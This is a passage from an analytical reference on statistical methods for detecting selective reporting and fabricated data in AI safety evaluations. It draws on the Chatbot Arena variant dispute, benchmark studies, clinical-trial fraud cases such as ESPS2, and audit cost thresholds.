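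In the 23 identical runs of LiveMCPBench described earlier, the average score was 69.4% and the best was 76.8%. On a test this noisy, a developer that published only the best run would have overstated the model's success rate by 7.4 percentage points without altering any results.

Selection is easier to detect when a developer does it on every test. If honest evaluators differed only by chance, ten independent tests, each reported as the best of ten runs, would give a combined z of about 4.9. The combined z drops to about 2.2 with 4 points of variation between evaluators, and to about 0.9 if the developer's results also have a correlation of 0.5 because it used the same grader throughout.

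### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry converts the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many unreleased variants on the site and make only one public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta also had 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

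Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' ratings, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which finished 38 points apart with nine other models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

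Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so did not really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that kept the higher rating would benefit from this kind of chance difference. Each rating had a margin of about ±21 points, which suggests a standard error of about 11. On average, the higher of two identical copies' ratings would then be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

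Arena had a better case against the paper's simulation. It objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ, not on measurements from the site. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. Under the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

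Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The lucky part of a variant's rating halves once it has received as many new votes as it had when the developer picked it. This defence is reasonable for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it wouldn't help the reader of a safety report, because a published score gets no new data.

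The organisers also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits users. According to The Decoder, they said that each developer decides how many variants to test. The argument has some force because variants can really differ. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has the same standard deviation. The version with the best measured score would be about 4.4 points above the average, and on average half of that advantage would be real. Users could count on getting the real half only if the developer released that version, and Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

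Arena said it planned to mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring the site to permanently publish the rating of every submitted variant.

### Where a score falls among the alternatives

Developers make many choices even within a single run, such as how to word the instructions. An outsider can try other reasonable wordings and see where the published score falls among the results. If the developer chose its wording without looking at the scores, the published score should be equally likely to fall anywhere in that distribution. If the developer tried ten wordings and published the best score, that score would fall at about the 91st percentile on average.

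*One prompt is not enough* did this for six small embedding models on 11 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for such models. Three language models wrote the instructions, and about 40 per task remained after near-duplicates were removed. The researchers ran every embedding model with every instruction and compared the results with the public leaderboard scores. For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median across instructions.

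A single score at the 91st percentile is weak evidence, because an honest developer would score that high about 9% of the time. The pattern across tasks is more useful. If a developer scored above the median on at least nine of 11 unrelated tasks, chance would be a poor explanation, since that happens by chance only about 3% of the time. But a high score can also be innocent, because a model trained on one particular wording would do well with it even if the developer had never tried another.

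Some published scores were too low. The three BGE models used the same instruction for all 11 tasks, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. On several tasks their published scores were near the bottom of the range, so their developer evidently hadn't searched for the best wording.

The wording of instructions can also distort comparisons between models. Any of six models could rank first when the researchers gave it its best instructions and gave the other five their worst. Even the smallest model, which ranked last on the ordinary leaderboard, could reach first place this way. No single developer controls the instructions on the public leaderboard, but a developer that tests rival models for its own report chooses the instructions for all of them.

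The researchers compare the practice to p-hacking, in which scientists try several analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. For safety tests, an outsider could vary the wording of the harmful requests or of the grader's instructions. This would require access to the same version of the model and dozens of repeat runs, so it suits an enhanced audit better than a screen of published reports.

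### Predicting the missing scores

When whole tests are missing, a reviewer can try to predict their results from the published ones. Lin and Lin put their developer-published scores in a table of models and benchmarks, where almost 90% of the cells were empty. They hid the scores for whole families of related benchmarks, fitted a statistical model to the rest, and used it to predict how the AI models would rank on the hidden benchmarks. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.84 for models with more published scores and 0.80 for a wider group.

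These are good predictions, but developers had chosen to publish the hidden scores too. If developers tend to publish only flattering scores, predictions based on those scores will be too high for the tests they left out. No analysis of the published table can reveal this, so someone has to run the missing tests.

A reviewer who did so could compare the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. Suppose that a developer ran ten tests and published the five with the most favorable residuals. If the predictions have a typical error of 9 points, the published five would score about 13 points higher on average than the other five, relative to prediction. There are 252 ways to choose five tests from ten, so a developer who ignored the results would have a 1 in 252 chance of choosing exactly the best five. A real developer would probably select less thoroughly, for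 example by dropping only the two worst results, and the evidence would be weaker.

The comparison also has to include only tests that the developer could plausibly have run. A model designed to write code may do badly on a test with images, but its developer may never have run it.

### Methods from meta-analysis

Researchers who combine studies in medicine and psychology have long worried that failed studies go unpublished, and they have developed tests to detect this. One of them, the excess-significance test, checks whether a group of studies has too many statistically significant results. The analyst first estimates each study's power, which is the probability that it would find a significant effect given its sample size and the likely size of the effect. The sum of these powers is the expected number of significant results. For example, if ten independent studies each had 50% power,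 about five should find a significant effect. The probability that all ten would is about 1 in 1,000, so if all ten published studies did, the analyst would suspect that some failed studies were missing.

A p-curve plots only the significant p-values. If no effect exists, they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about 20% of them should be below 0.01. If the effect is real and each study has 50% power, about 54% should be below 0.01. Many p-values just under 0.05 suggest that the researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold.

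AI safety reports break most of the assumptions behind these methods:

- A p-curve needs p-values and a threshold that decides what gets published. A safety report usually gives percentages, and a developer choosing the best of its results has no reason to stop at a particular threshold.
- Both methods need independent results. Several scores in one report usually share a model, a grader and software, so they tend to be good or bad together.
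- Calculating power requires a standard error and an estimate of the true effect, and the estimate will be too high if it comes from results that were themselves selected. The expected number of successes will then also be too high, which hides the excess.

A reviewer could adapt the first method to a developer's claim that its new model is safer than the old one on every measure. Suppose the report lists 12 measures and the true improvement on each is half the standard error of the comparison. Each measure then has a 69% chance of showing an improvement, and all 12 would show one only about 1% of the time. If the true improvement equals the standard error, that probability rises to about 13%, and it rises further if the measures are correlated. The result therefore depends mostly on how much safer the reviewer assumes the new model is.

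Neither method would be needed if reports stated how many attempts the developer had made, but developers rarely disclose this even for training. In *The novelty exposed*, only four of 40 technical reports mentioned more than one training run. Language models classified the reports for that study, so the count may be slightly wrong.

### Epoch AI's permutation test

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the most direct test of whether developers favour particular benchmarks. Most of its researchers work at Epoch AI, and two work at Google DeepMind, which funded the research and is one of the companies whose reporting the test covers.

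The researchers first divided the benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. The other benchmarks were mostly newer and harder, so to make the groups comparable the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left 9 benchmarks that developers had reported and 10 that they had not. The reported group included Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but otherwise mostly covered skills such as coding, mathematics and using a computer.

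Next, the researchers estimated each model's ability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups. They repeated the analysis with a different anchor each time and averaged the results. The paper counts 20 anchors, although 9 and 10 add up to 19. On average, the models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference was equivalent to two or three months of progress.

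Finally, the researchers tested how often such a difference would arise by chance. For each anchor, they ignored the real labels, split the other benchmarks at random into two equal groups, and measured the difference again, repeating this 100 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors, with an average of 0.22, so none was significant at the 5% level. The 20 p-values all come from nearly the same data, so they don't amount to 20 separate tests.

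With so few benchmarks, only a large effect could have been significant. An average p-value of 0.22 implies that the differences between random splits had a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in one direction or both. A difference would then have to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be worth six to eight months. The result is therefore good evidence against very large distortions but little evidence about small ones. The observed difference is also in the direction that selective reporting would produce.

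Even a significant difference would not have shown that developers hid bad results. They might have trained their models harder on the skills that the popular benchmarks measure, and the models might really be better at those skills.

The test also cannot flag an individual developer. If OpenAI alone had published a score on a benchmark, the test would count that benchmark as reported for all eight developers, including any that had run it and withheld the result. A test of one developer would have to compare outsiders' scores on the benchmarks that the developer had reported with outsiders' scores on those it had not. Most developers would have fewer than 19 suitable benchmarks, so this test would be even less sensitive.

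### Why a missing test proves little

Developers rarely report the same tests, so it is hard to tell which tests a developer ought to have reported and didn't. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent in 16.0%.

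Suppose that 10% of developers have run a certain test and are hiding a bad result, and that 16% of the others publish a score on it. A missing score raises the probability that a developer is hiding a bad result from 10% to only about 12%, because 84% of the developers who aren't hiding one also have no score.

Reviewers might learn more from a test that a developer reported for several models in a row and then dropped. But developers also drop tests for ordinary reasons, such as when every new model gets nearly full marks. Baack and colleagues found that announcements during 2025 increasingly featured tests of AI agents, while mathematics and coding tests became less common, so a developer that stopped reporting a coding test that year may only have been following that trend.

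The survey covers announcements but not model cards, where developers publish most of their safety results. Safety reporting could therefore be more consistent than the survey found, although developers also use internal safety tests that nobody else can run. Baack and colleagues found that developers increasingly highlight benchmarks they created themselves, including ten from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell that a result is missing if it comes from a private test the developer never mentioned.

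### Registering tests in advance

The methods above are all ways to estimate how many results a developer had to choose from. Advance registration would record that number directly. Before testing, the developer would deposit a plan with an outside body, listing the tests, the model version, the requests, the grader, the number of runs and how it will combine the results into a score. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, for much the same reason. The outside body could keep the plan sealed until the model's release if it has to stay confidential.

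Registration would make the best-of-*N* problem much easier to handle. If the plan specifies ten runs, the developer has to publish all ten scores or their average, and a reader who sees only one run's score knows that nine are missing. A developer could still try 40 wordings of the instructions, but readers would know that the published score was the best of 40 and could discount it.

A missing result would also become evidence of concealment. Suppose, as before, that 10% of developers are hiding a bad result on a test, but that every developer has registered the test and 95% of those with nothing to hide publish their results. A missing result would then raise the probability of concealment from 10% to about 69%. In the other 31% of cases, the developer would have a legitimate reason, such as broken software or a cancelled model, so developers should have a chance to explain before anyone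 draws conclusions.

In the example at the start of this reference, a developer tried five jailbreaks and published only the two that failed. If it had registered all five beforehand, a reader could find the three missing results by comparing the registered tests with the published ones. But the developer could try all five in private and then register only the two it expected its model to pass. Preventing this requires someone else to control the test and record every attempt. Chatbot Arena can do this because developers have to submit their models to the site, but a developer that tests its model on its own computers can run as many unrecorded trials as it likes.

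## How well has screening caught fabricated data when the truth was known?

Unlike a developer that runs a test ten times and publishes only the best result, one that fabricates data has to invent numbers that look like real test results, and people are often bad at this. Most of the evidence on whether statistics can catch fabrication comes from clinical trials, where investigators have occasionally established which data were false.

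Screening has rarely been tested on data where the truth was known. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 studies that used established monitoring methods. In seven of them, the researchers knew which data were false, but four of these studies had created the false data by altering genuine data. Only three used real fraud in unaltered data, and two of those used the same stroke trial.

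### One fraudulent centre among 60

That trial, the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2), ran from 1989 to 1995. It compared aspirin and dipyridamole, another drug that hinders clotting, with placebos in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre, number 2013, enrolled 438 patients. Most of them were real people with the right disease, but they never received the trial's drugs. The investigator responsible was later convicted.

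In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron and colleagues tested whether software could find this centre from the data alone. Their analysts received the database in 2020 and did not know which centre was fraudulent, what it had done or how much of its data was false.

The software ran 838 tests on each centre, comparing its data with the data from all the others. Of these, 337 covered missing values and reporting rates, 319 covered categorical data and 167 covered continuous measurements such as blood pressure. The other 15 covered counts, weekend visits and correlations. Mixed-effects models allowed for ordinary variation between centres.

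The software then combined each centre's p-values into a weighted geometric mean:

average p = exp(Σ *wⱼ* ln *pⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*)

Here *pⱼ* is the p-value of test *j* and *wⱼ* is its weight. Tests that are highly correlated with others get less weight, so that a single anomaly isn't counted repeatedly.

This average is not itself a p-value. An ordinary centre's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a geometric mean of about 0.37. If all 838 tests were independent and had equal weight, even 0.33 would be more than three standard deviations too low. Real tests overlap, so the software used resampling to work out how often chance would produce an average as low as the centre's. The final score is:

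score = −log₁₀(resampled p-value)

A score of 1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and each further point makes the p-value ten times smaller. The software flagged the five centres that scored above 1.3.

| Centre | Patients | Score | What made it unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more diseases |
| 2013 (fraudulent) | 438 | 4.1 | No minor adverse events, little variation, many missing values |
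| C | 15 | 1.6 | Odd vital signs and laboratory results, two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.5 | Severe handicap at the start, poor use of the drugs |
| E | 143 | 1.5 | More existing illness, half the patients dropped out |

The fraudulent centre, centre 2013, ranked second. Centre A ranked first because it had enrolled an unusual group of patients. De Viron and colleagues thought the other three flagged centres would have deserved a closer look during the trial, but chance could explain them, since about three of 59 honest centres should exceed a 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 60 centres would have left only centre A and centre 2013.

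The researchers also repeated the analysis on progressively earlier versions of the database. The software could have flagged centre 2013 in May 1991, with 25% of its eventual data, but not with 20%. The trial team began a detailed statistical check of the centre in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. The software might therefore have saved about 13 months, although in May 1991 it ranked three other centres as more suspicious.

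De Viron and colleagues acknowledge that they used cleaned data, which may have made the fraud easier to detect. Most of them also worked for CluePoints, the company that sells the software. A simpler method developed by van den Bor and colleagues found the same centre using only data collected when patients joined. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, report that under some settings this method always flagged the centre, with a false positive rate of 2%. The result therefore depends less on one company's software, but both methods were tested on the same case of fraud.

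### Planted errors and invented patients

Researchers can create more known cases by planting false data in a genuine trial. In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) describe programs they wrote to look for rounding, weekend dates, strange correlations and values too close to or too far from the average. They ran the programs on a trial whose data had already been checked, on an ongoing trial, and on a trial in which they had planted errors and invented patients. The programs found few errors in the checked data and more in the other two trials.

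At one centre, the programs caught two invented patients because several of their measurements were all close to the average. A common way to measure this is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the list of a patient's measurements, *m* is the list of averages, and *S* describes how the measurements vary together. With ten normally distributed measurements, *D*² averages 10. Only about one real patient in 270 would have a value below 2, because few people are average in every respect. In a trial of 7,000 patients, though, about 26 real ones would fall below 2, so two such patients at the same centre are more suspicious than two at different centres.

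The programs also caught a centre with too few serious adverse events, but they missed several invented patients because some of the invented data didn't fit the programs' assumptions and some centres had too few invented patients to stand out. Kirkwood and Hackshaw do not say how many patients they planted or how many the programs missed, so their test gives no sensitivity or false positive rate.

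Knepper and colleagues tested statistical screening on a lung disease trial that included data known to be fabricated. Clinicians invented data for 43 patients at seven of the trial's 178 sites. A team of clinicians, statisticians and others then reviewed the results of many statistical checks and devised a rule for flagging sites. On one version of the full trial, the rule flagged 45 sites, including six of the seven with invented data. On another, it flagged 28, including five of the seven. On two smaller versions with about 60 sites each, it flagged five of the seven in one and three in the other. The team wrote its rule after seeing the results of the checks, so the rule might do worse on a new trial.

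In O'Kelly's smaller experiment, the method caught one of three sites with data that doctors had helped invent and wrongly flagged one of 19 others. Pogue and colleagues studied real fraud in POISE, a heart trial. Several of their models had both sensitivity and specificity (the share of sound sites left unflagged) above 80%. One of these models flagged only two of 180 sites in HOPE, a trial with no known fraud. That is a good false positive rate, but sensitivity can't be measured in a trial without fraud.

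All these figures may overstate how well the methods perform, because Cragg and colleagues reported the best available result for each one. Of the 21 reports they found that had assessed a monitoring method in some way, nine had no information about which sites really had problems. They concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use in deciding which sites to monitor.

### Researchers who fabricated data on request

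For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink and colleagues paid psychologists to invent results. In the first of two studies, 39 researchers made up averages and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The study compared these with results from 36 laboratories that had run the same experiments for Many Labs, a large replication project in which no laboratory had much to gain from cheating.

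The invented effects were too large, with a median correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.66 for the genuine ones. Depending on the experiment, 54% to 67% of the invented effects were larger than all 36 genuine effects. If a screen used the largest of 36 genuine results as its threshold, a new honest laboratory would exceed it about one time in 37.

A test for unnaturally similar standard deviations caught nine of the 39 fabricators and flagged none of the 36 genuine laboratories when it allowed the spread to differ between experiments and conditions. When Hartgerink and colleagues assumed that the spread was the same throughout, the test flagged all 75 datasets. A test for suspiciously high p-values did about as well as guessing.

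In the second study, 28 researchers invented more detailed data for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word such as "red". Each researcher made up an average response time and a standard deviation for 25 imaginary participants in two conditions. In 25 of the 28 datasets, the overall effect was outside the range that 21 laboratories found in genuine data.

The spread of the standard deviations also perfectly separated the invented data from the genuine, but only when the researchers compared the two groups directly. The usual significance test would have flagged every genuine dataset too, because its model of chance did not fit real response times. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic and advise against widespread automatic use of these tests.

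It is hard to know how well volunteers represent real fraudsters. They knew that statisticians would examine their data and could win a bonus for being hard to catch, but they risked nothing if they were caught. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing retracted psychology papers with legitimate ones. Unusually large effects again distinguished the two groups, although some of the retracted papers may have attracted suspicion because their effects were so large. The other three methods did no better than chance.

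### Catching one fraud does not measure sensitivity

The table includes the tests with reported counts and gives a 95% interval for each test's sensitivity. It assumes that every centre not known to be false was honest.

| Test | False cases flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity | Genuine cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Viron and colleagues, stroke trial | 1 of 1 | 3–100% | 4 of 59 |
| Knepper and colleagues, full trial | 6 of 7 | 42–100% | 39 of 171 |
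| Knepper and colleagues, worst smaller version | 3 of 7 | 10–82% | 8 of about 50 |
| O'Kelly | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | 1 of 19 |
| Hartgerink and colleagues, similar standard deviations | 9 of 39 | 11–39% | 0 of 36 |
| Hartgerink and colleagues, Stroop effect outside genuine range | 25 of 28 | 72–98% | 0 of 21 |

De Viron and colleagues showed that their method can find a large fraud. However, the trial contained only one, and a method that catches just one fraud in 20 would still have a 5% chance of catching it. The result gives more information about false positives, because the trial had 59 other centres.

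The last row shows zero by definition, because the range was taken from the genuine data. A new honest laboratory would fall outside the range of 21 other honest ones about 9% of the time.

Sensitivity also depends on how much data is false. Centre 2013 had 438 patients, yet the software flagged it only after about a quarter of its data had arrived. Knepper's seven sites had only about six invented patients each, so no single sensitivity figure could describe both kinds of fraud.

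Everyday use of these methods rarely improves estimates of how well they catch fabricated data. Kuzman, Bezlepko and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, gave each of 253 sites in an antibiotic study a fraud score and selected the 14 highest for telephone interviews. Two sites refused, two could not dispel the suspicion, and ten gave plausible answers. The researchers excluded the first four sites from the analysis but never established whether those sites had fabricated data. They didn't interview the other 239 sites, so nobody knows how many frauds the score missed.

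### The traces that fabrication leaves

Invented data often vary too little. Someone making up blood pressures tends to choose plausible values and leave out the extremes that real patients produce. If genuine readings have a standard deviation of 15, a group of 30 patients would have a standard deviation of 10 or less only about one time in 230. At centre 2013, pulse, blood pressure and many laboratory results varied too little from patient to patient and from visit to visit.

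*A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* describes a more detailed version of this check. This version first adjusts blood results for relevant differences between patients, then compares centres on the average, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur) of their results.

Uneven last digits are a less reliable sign of fabrication. The last digit of a precise measurement should be each of 0 to 9 about equally often, while people inventing numbers may favour some digits. But a nurse who rounds every blood pressure to the nearest 5 also produces uneven last digits. In the Stroop study, the last-digit test flagged at most two of the 28 invented datasets and up to two of the 21 genuine ones.

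First digits are even harder to use. Under Benford's law, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. The law suits data that range over several orders of magnitude, such as city populations. Response times don't range that widely, and when Hartgerink and colleagues tested average response times against the law, the test flagged every dataset, real or invented.

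Dates can reveal fabricated data. ESPS2 did not accept weekend visits, so the software checked for them. Kuzman and colleagues checked whether several patients had joined on the same day or had identical patterns of follow-up visits.

Fabricated data may also lack correlations found in real data. Someone who invents weight and blood pressure separately may forget that heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure. In the Stroop study, given one invented and one genuine dataset, the correlation tests would pick out the invented one between 55% and 84% of the time, depending on the correlation, compared with 50% for guessing.

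Forgers also leave out ordinary events. Centre 2013 reported serious adverse events but no minor ones, which is very unlikely among 438 stroke patients.

Almost all these checks need individual records, because an average doesn't show the digits, dates or correlations behind it. The main exception is the check for unusually large effects, and another is the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible for the number of people tested. Gray Swan's rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, mentioned earlier, would fail this test if each scenario had been run once and marked pass or fail. GRIM was among the methods that did no better than chance in Crone's study, so an impossible figure in a safety report would justify asking for a correction but would be weak evidence of fraud.

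### What carries over to AI safety reports

The results from clinical trials depend on having a lot of comparable data. ESPS2 had 60 centres under one protocol and enough patient records for 838 tests per centre. An AI safety report might contain a dozen percentages, and few other evaluators may have run the same tests. De Viron and colleagues recommend their method for trials with at least five sites. The eight evaluators in the earlier example would meet that minimum, but only if each evaluator shared its individual results.

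Centre A's patients were different enough to rank it above a centre that really had fabricated data, even though every centre followed the same protocol. AI evaluators have less in common than these centres did, so a screen would probably flag even more of them for innocent reasons.

Comparing the size of a result with genuine results for the same test is the screening method that applies best to AI safety evaluations, because it needs only published figures. It worked for Hartgerink and colleagues because 36 laboratories had run the same experiments. Joint tests by government institutes could provide a similar comparison for AI models, although they involve far fewer evaluators.

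Trial centres and developers may also have different motives for fabricating data. A trial centre that invents patients has no need to make the drug look better, and excluding centre 2013 did not materially change the results of ESPS2. A developer that fabricates a safety result presumably wants a flattering one, which makes an extreme score more likely. But a careful developer could invent a score within the usual range for other models.

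### What item-by-item test logs would make possible

An item-by-item log of an AI safety evaluation would be close to the patient records in a clinical trial. For each request, it could include the time, the exact model version, the model's answer and its length, and the grader's mark. Most of the checks used in clinical trials would then have a counterpart.

| Check in a clinical trial | Counterpart in a test log | Innocent explanation |
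|---|---|---|
| Too little variation between patients | Success rates too similar across random batches of requests | Batches balanced by difficulty |
| Impossible or unlikely dates | Requests dated before the model version existed, or answered impossibly fast | Wrong clock, stored answers |
| Missing correlations | Longer answers that take no longer to generate | Variable load on the computers |
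| Missing minor events | No errors, timeouts or repeated attempts | Records cleaned before sharing |
| Identical laboratory results | Identical long answers to different requests | A fixed refusal message |

Suppose a developer reports a 10% attack success rate for 1,000 requests, run in ten random batches of 100. The number of successes per batch should have a standard deviation of about 3. If every batch had between 9 and 11 successes, the results would be suspiciously even, because chance alone would produce that only about one time in 15,000.

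In the earlier example of a developer that entered "refused" for 600 requests it never ran, the log would contain no answers or running times for those requests unless the developer invented them too. That might not be difficult, since real refusals are short and repetitive and the developer could use its own model to write fake ones. The trials and psychology experiments mostly tested people who had invented numbers, so their detection rates may not apply to logs fabricated by software.

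Asking for the underlying data can reveal problems before anyone runs a statistical test. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how Miyakawa, a journal editor, asked for the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. The researchers immediately withdrew 21, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the reported results. This doesn't prove fraud in any of the 40, since researchers may also lose data or have to protect participants. AI developers may have a good reason not to publish their logs, because records of successful attacks can contain dangerous instructions, but they could still show the logs privately to an auditor.

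## How often is a flag wrong, and do targeted audits find more than untargeted ones?

An audit takes time and money, and one prompted by a false flag also puts an honest evaluator under suspicion. Whether a screen is worth using therefore depends on how many of its flags are right, and on whether auditors who follow the flags find more than auditors who pick reports at random. Nobody knows either for AI safety reports, but we can calculate what to expect under stated assumptions, and targeted inspections have been tried in clinical trials and by hospital regulators.

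### Rare problems make flags unreliable

Suppose reviewers screen 200 safety reports, of which 10 are misleading. A screen with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 6 of the misleading reports and, on average, 9.5 of the 190 sound ones, so 39% of its flags would be right. A stricter screen, with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 4 misleading reports and, on average, 1.9 sound ones. 68% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 6 of the 10 misleading reports.

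The looser screen flags 15 or 16 of the 200 reports, and six of those are misleading. Most of its flags are therefore wrong, but auditors who picked the same number of reports at random would find fewer than one misleading report on average.

All these inputs are assumptions. The share of AI safety reports that are misleading is unknown, and the tests on fabricated data in the previous section gave very different sensitivities. The general formula shows how much the unknown share matters:

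positive predictive value = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of reports that are misleading, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate.

| Misleading reports among 200 | Flags that are right, looser screen | Flags that are right, stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 29% |
| 10 | 39% | 68% |
| 40 | 75% | 91% |

If only 2 of the 200 reports were misleading, a developer could fairly reply that a flag from the looser screen is wrong about nine times in ten.

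The HOPE heart trial had no known fraud, so the two flags described earlier both count as false, and Cragg and colleagues put the method's positive predictive value there at zero. In the lung disease trial with invented patients, the method's best result across the four versions of the data was 3 correct flags out of 11, or 27%.

Some common measures hide this problem. The looser screen in the example classifies 93% of the 200 reports correctly, but a screen that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of them. The share of unflagged reports that are sound is also a poor guide, because almost any method scores highly on it when problems are rare. Cragg and colleagues found that monitoring methods often did well on this measure, and they thought it might reassure people who worry about missing serious errors. In O'Kelly's small experiment, 90% of the unflagged sites were honest, compared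 with 86% of all the sites.

### When is an audit worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that a particular report is misleading, *B* the harm that an audit would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the audit. Auditing the report is worthwhile when:

*pB* > *C*

If an audit costs $20,000 and auditing a misleading report would avoid $200,000 of harm, reviewers should audit any report with more than a 10% chance of being misleading. The estimate of avoided harm, *B*, has to allow for audits that fail to find the problem or finish after the damage is done.

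This rule leaves out the harm to honest evaluators, who may lose customers or spend weeks answering questions. If wrongly suspecting one does harm worth *W*, reviewers should audit when *pB* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*C* + *W*) / (*B* + *W*)

With *W* at $40,000, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The threshold depends only on the ratios between the dollar amounts, so reviewers don't need a reliable dollar figure for the harm from a misleading safety report, which few people could give. They can get the same answer by judging that the harm avoided is ten times the cost of an audit and that the harm from a false suspicion is twice the cost of an audit.

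Reviewers should apply the threshold to each report, not to the average of all flagged reports. Suppose the two screens in the example use the same score with different cut-offs. Loosening the cut-off adds 2 misleading reports and 7.6 sound ones, so only 21% of the extra flags are right. The looser cut-off is worthwhile if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 25%, even though 39% of all its flags are right. With *W* at $40,000, the stricter cut-off gives a net benefit of $606,000 and the looser one $510,000. If false suspicion cost nothing, the figures would be $682,000 and $890,000.

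To turn the rule into a cut-off for a z-score, reviewers need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is for a misleading report than for a sound one. They should audit when it exceeds:

(1 − π)/π × (*C* + *W*)/(*B* − *C*)

With 5% of reports misleading and the costs above, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 6.3. Suppose that z-scores are centred on 0 for sound reports and −2 for misleading ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers should then audit reports with z below −1.9. If only 1% of reports were misleading, the cut-off would move to −2.7. Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off of two or three standard deviations is therefore implicitly assuming something about how common misleading reports are and how much an audit costs.

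Reviewers can also reduce the costs. Keeping a flag private until the audit is over might cut *W* to $5,000, which would lower the threshold to 12% and make the looser cut-off worthwhile again. Starting with a cheap step, such as asking the developer to explain the result, would lower the threshold further. The threshold should probably be lower for tests for help with biological weapons than for tests for rude language, because a misleading result could do much more harm.

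### Visits to flagged and unflagged trial sites

The most direct test of targeting is TEMPER, a study within three large cancer trials run by University College London. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The trial teams already used warning signs, called triggers, to decide which hospitals to visit. Each trial had 10 to 17 triggers, including late forms, slow answers to questions about data, departures from the protocol, and a general feeling that something was wrong.

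The researchers paired each of 42 flagged sites with an unflagged one that had joined at about the same time and had a similar number of patients. On average, the flagged sites had set off 4.0 triggers and the unflagged ones 0.8. Monitors visited both sites in each pair, usually within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks. A committee that did not know which sites were flagged reviewed the grading of all the serious findings.

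The main result gave little support for targeting. Monitors found at least one new serious problem at 37 of the 42 flagged sites (88.1%) and at 34 of the 42 unflagged ones (81.0%). The difference of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval −8.3 to 22.5) could easily be due to chance.

Most of the serious findings concerned consent, and most of those concerned re-consent, which means asking patients to sign again after the trial information changes. Before the first analysis, the committee had recommended that the researchers also calculate the results without re-consent findings, because many of these changes were minor. With those findings left out, monitors found problems at 85.7% of flagged sites and 59.5% of unflagged ones, a difference of 26.2 points (95% interval 8.0 to 44.4). With all consent findings left out, the figures were 69.0% and 45.2%.

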